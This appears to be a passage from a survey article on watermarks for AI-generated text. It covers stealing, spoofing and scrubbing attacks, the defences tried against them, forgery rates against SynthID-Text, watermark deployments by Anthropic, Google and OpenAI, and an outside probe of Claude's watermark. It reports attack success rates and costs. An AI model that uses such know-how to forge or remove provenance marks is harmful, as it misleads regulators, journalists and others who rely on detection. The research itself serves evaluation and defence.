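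Later researchers have often cited the paper in arguments about deployment. An and colleagues credit it with "calling into question optimistic deployment claims". In *SoK*, a 2025 survey, Dang, Lai and colleagues concluded that language-model watermarks are not ready for use, but mainly because they make the models less useful. They consider spoofing a narrower problem, since it works only on certain watermarks and usually needs many queries. The Zurich experiments support the point about certain watermarks better than the point about queries, because 30,000 queries cost so little. In 2026, Phan and colleagues listed watermark stealing, along with removal and spoofing, among the attacks that a meaningful claim of robustness has to address.

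## Defences, later attacks and the watermarks now in use

### Using several keys

Watermark stealing works because thousands of answers written with the same key reveal the same rules. One defence is to pick one of several secret keys at random for each answer. The attacker's data then mixes several sets of green lists, and a token that is green under one key may be red under the others.

Jovanović and colleagues tested this defence on SelfHash, again giving the attacker 30,000 answers. With three keys, the forgeries still succeeded 81% of the time on creative writing and 78% on harmful prompts. With four keys, or about 7,500 answers per key, the rates were 68% and 73%. The researchers suspect that the clearest evidence for each key comes from different phrases, so the keys rarely favour different words at the same point in a forgery.

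Adding more keys raises the risk of false positives, because a detector that tries every key has more chances to flag unwatermarked text. If each of four keys has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the combined rate is close to 4 in 1,000 unless the owner raises the threshold. Switching keys at every token makes this much worse. With γ = 0.25 and two keys, an ordinary token has about a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of being green under at least one of them, which makes the watermark very hard to tell from chance.

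A large set of keys can also make scrubbing easier, because averaging the model's answers over many keys shows how it would write without a watermark. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pang and colleagues, who found that switching keys with every answer helped scrubbers unless the number of keys was small.

### Recognising a forgery

Another approach is to check suspicious texts for forgery after they pass the detector. Gloaguen and colleagues, including the three ETH researchers, built statistical tests for this. A forger's green tokens cluster in common phrases, so the tests look for a link between how common a phrase is and how often its tokens are green. The tests had high power against the forgeries the researchers tried, all made by attackers who had learned the watermark from the model's outputs.

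The weaker this link is, the more text the owner needs. Suppose the correlation between a phrase's frequency and its colour is 0.1 in forged text and zero in genuine text (both numbers are invented). By the usual approximation, a test with a 1% false positive rate needs about 1,000 tokens to catch 80% of such forgeries. If the correlation is 0.05, the test needs about 4,000 tokens. A single forged email would often be too short, but an owner facing a campaign of forged texts could test them together.

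These tests do not help against forgers who have not learned the watermark's rules. In what Pang and colleagues call piggyback spoofing, someone inserts a false or harmful passage into genuine watermarked text. Most of the tokens still come from the watermarked model, so the link that the tests detect is missing.

### Redesigning the green lists

In a 2025 paper on resisting both scrubbing and spoofing, Shen, Huang and Wan changed how the context determines the green list. In their design, several tokens in the context can support detection independently, so if an edit destroys one, the detector can still use another. The owner can then use a longer context, which is harder to learn, without making the watermark as fragile as it would otherwise be. The researchers reported large gains against spoofing and smaller ones against scrubbing.

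Carmona and colleagues proposed KeyedLex in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*. It changes the green list once per sentence instead of once per token, and the grammar of the previous sentence determines which of four lists applies. A paraphrase usually changes a sentence's words more than its grammar. Even if an edit changes the grammar, the detector tries all four lists on every sentence, and the right one tends to stand out.

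An attacker can work out when the list changes, because the grammar is visible, but still has to learn which tokens are on each list. The 2024 stealing attack produced forgeries that passed KeyedLex's detector 22% of the time on one model and 8% on another. The best of the other forgers succeeded 33% and 56% of the time on the same models. The detector also missed about one in eight genuine watermarked texts on the smaller model, at a false positive rate of 1%. It relies on finding where sentences end, so removing the punctuation roughly halved its signal.

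### SynthID-Text and distortion-free watermarks

Most watermarks now in use belong to a different family, called distortion-free watermarks, which leave the model's word probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text does this with a tournament. The system draws several candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities, pairs them off and uses a key to decide each match. The key gives each candidate a random-looking 0 or 1, which depends on both the candidate and the context. The candidate with the higher number wins, and ties are broken at random.

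Suppose the four draws after "the weather was cold and" are "overcast", "grey", "windy" and "grey". If the first key gives 1 to "overcast" and "windy" and 0 to "grey", both copies of "grey" are eliminated. The choice between "overcast" and "windy" then depends on a second key. The detector recomputes these numbers and averages them over the text, which gives about one half for ordinary writing and more for watermarked text.

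If the keys were new each time, every draw would have the same chance of winning, and the watermark would leave no preference to learn. In practice the owner has to reuse keys, so the same words keep winning after the same context. Jovanović and colleagues pointed this out in 2024. They thought distortion-free schemes might resist stealing, because their own attack depends on changes in word frequencies, but they expected that someone might exploit the reused keys. They suggested reconsidering the advice in *Mark My Words* that owners did not need the distortion-free property.

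Carmona and colleagues later ran the 2024 attack and two others against SynthID-Text as Google released it. The table gives the results for the best forger and the most damaging edit. A forgery counted as successful if a detector with a 5% false positive rate classified it as watermarked, however badly it read. The signal lost is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the edit removed. Each cell lists the result for OPT-1.3B first, then Mistral-7B.

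| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 100% / 100% | 15% / 18% |
| One-token scheme | 94% / 90% | 37% / 41% |
| KeyedLex | 33% / 56% | 53% / 60% |
| Longer-context green lists | 5% / 7% | 93% / 80% |
| SynthID-Text | 6% / 9% | 66% / 68% |

Of 600 forgeries of SynthID-Text, 9% passed, which is barely more than the rate for ordinary text. The difference is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, which suggests that the attacker learned something, but too little to be useful. The 2024 attack worked well on the one-token scheme in the same experiment, so poor execution alone does not explain its failure on SynthID-Text.

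A long context may be enough to explain why SynthID-Text resisted, so it is less clear that being distortion-free helped. Green lists with a longer context did just as well even though they change the word probabilities, but Carmona and colleagues attacked them only with a simple counting method that learned from 200 texts. The 2024 attack also had less data than before, with 5,000 to 12,000 watermarked texts instead of 30,000.

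SynthID-Text was much weaker against editing. Its detector had separated watermarked from ordinary text almost perfectly, but editing removed two thirds of the signal, lowering the AUROC from about 1 to about 0.67. The editing tests did not use stolen rules to guide the paraphrases, the step that had made the biggest difference to scrubbing in 2024. Unigram's strong results in the right-hand column are therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who has first learned its list.

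### Newer attacks

Zhang and colleagues later needed 2,000 watermarked texts to match the results an earlier stealing method got with 10,000. At the prices Jovanović and colleagues used, 2,000 texts would have cost less than $3 if they were as long as those in the 2024 experiments.

An attacker can also skip the scores and train a model on watermarked text until it reproduces the watermark. An and colleagues did this in *DITTO* and reported better results than the 2024 attack. Carmona and colleagues tried a simpler version with 10,000 texts. It forged the Unigram watermark at least 97% of the time, but passed SynthID-Text's detector only 5% of the time on one model and 9% on the other. They did not test *DITTO* itself.

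*RLSpoofer* (2026) is more pessimistic about distortion-free schemes. Its attack needs neither the watermark's rules nor access to the detector, and builds on evidence that even distortion-free watermarks leave text statistically different from human writing. The paper tests the attack with five attacker models on six watermarking schemes and concludes that it exposes "critical vulnerabilities". Carmona and colleagues did not include this attack either, so their low forgery rates show only that SynthID-Text resists three particular methods.

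### The watermarks now in use

In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues argued that publishing the attack was safe partly because they knew of no text watermark in use. Some are now in use, and since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. About 190 organisations signed an accompanying code of practice in July, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

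The Act requires marking methods to be robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. It is open to argument whether this includes resistance to forgery. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) treats how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of the mark's reliability.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Since August, new models have carried the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. By early December, its list of supported models had 19 entries. Some of these models may not carry the mark reliably when users change certain sampling settings.

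Google began watermarking its models' text earlier. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Google had put SynthID in all its Gemini text models but had heavily restricted access to the detector. Aaronson designed a related watermark at OpenAI in 2022, but the company decided not to deploy it. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, the primary goal of Google's method is to help owners recognise their model's text without affecting how the model works or reducing the quality of its writing. A watermark can meet that goal even if it is easy to remove on purpose.

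OpenAI announced its own text watermark on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company calls watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. The 1% target is ten times the false positive rate Jovanović and colleagues used in their main experiments.

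### What a detected mark means

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected watermark as a signal that Claude may have processed the text, and as "not fully conclusive". Even without an attacker, a mark does not show who wrote something, because Claude might have translated or summarised someone else's work, or a person might have changed the text afterwards. Claude chooses every word of a translation it produces, so the whole text carries the watermark, though the ideas may be entirely the original author's.

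Axios (2026), in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*, raised the case of press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own press releases and end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic replied that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's word choices in the text for the detector to find much. The risk grows as Claude rewrites more of the text.

The help page and the August article, as first published, discuss editing and removal but not forgery. The warning that people may change marked text in effect covers piggyback spoofing, but not stealing attacks, which produce text that Claude never processed. Because Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, a forgery could wrongly implicate Anthropic but could not implicate a particular customer, which was one of the harms researchers feared in 2024.

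Anthropic offers Claude's detector only in a private preview, to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Most attackers therefore cannot test their forgeries, but the attacker in the main 2024 experiments could not do so either.

Anthropic plans to widen access to its detector, which will make the detector's output matter more. Anthropic's article describes the result as a likelihood. A numerical score would help an attacker more than a yes-or-no answer.

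Attackers may also have unwatermarked text from the same model, because Anthropic added the watermark to older models that had already been generating text without it for months. Such text made little difference to the 2024 attack, but none of the studies above measured how much it helps against SynthID-Text.

### An outside test of Claude

Before trying to steal a watermark, an attacker may want to know whether an outsider can detect it. Desyatirikov (2026) examined this on Claude in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, using only prompts and answers. In the test, the model finishes a short sentence with one of four words, and the text just before the choice is varied. A keyed watermark should make the model favour the same word after a given context, whatever the rest of the sentence contains, while an unwatermarked model should show no such pattern.

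An existing version of this test worked on an open model with SynthID-Text but found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks. Desyatirikov showed one way this could happen. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a context has already appeared in the same answer. If the software also counts contexts in the user's prompt, asking the model to copy a phrase switches off the watermark in the text being tested. Experiments on the open model confirmed that this would hide the watermark, but could not show whether Claude's software works that way.

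A redesigned test had Claude write out a long number before choosing a word, and varied only the last digit. On Fable, the average share of one word differed by 57 percentage points between the digits after which it was most and least common. On Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked, the differences were 7 and 12 points. The main statistic was significant, but Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused much more often for some digits than for others, which could have produced a false pattern. Desyatirikov had decided in advance to treat the result as inconclusive if refusals were uneven, and reported it as such.

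Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the watermark to both comparison models. Desyatirikov sent Sonnet 5 the same prompts as before, and it refused none of them. The difference rose from 12 to 47 points, and its pattern closely matched Fable's. A natural preference for certain words would not explain why the pattern appeared only after the watermark was added. Two newer watermarked models also showed the pattern.

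Haiku 4.5 did not, although Anthropic lists it as watermarked, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. The test can also mislead, since an open model with no watermark showed a difference of 59 points, as large as Fable's. The before-and-after comparison on Sonnet 5 is therefore much stronger evidence than the size of the effect on Fable. Desyatirikov concluded that a keyed watermark was the most plausible explanation, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a particular answer carried one.

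If the pattern comes from the watermark, Claude's watermark cannot use a new, independent key for every request, because the preferences would then average out. It could still rotate through a small set of keys, the defence that reduced forgery only modestly in 2024. Desyatirikov did not try to recover the keys or to forge or remove the watermark. Carmona and colleagues tried to forge the watermark in Google's released version of SynthID-Text, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public.
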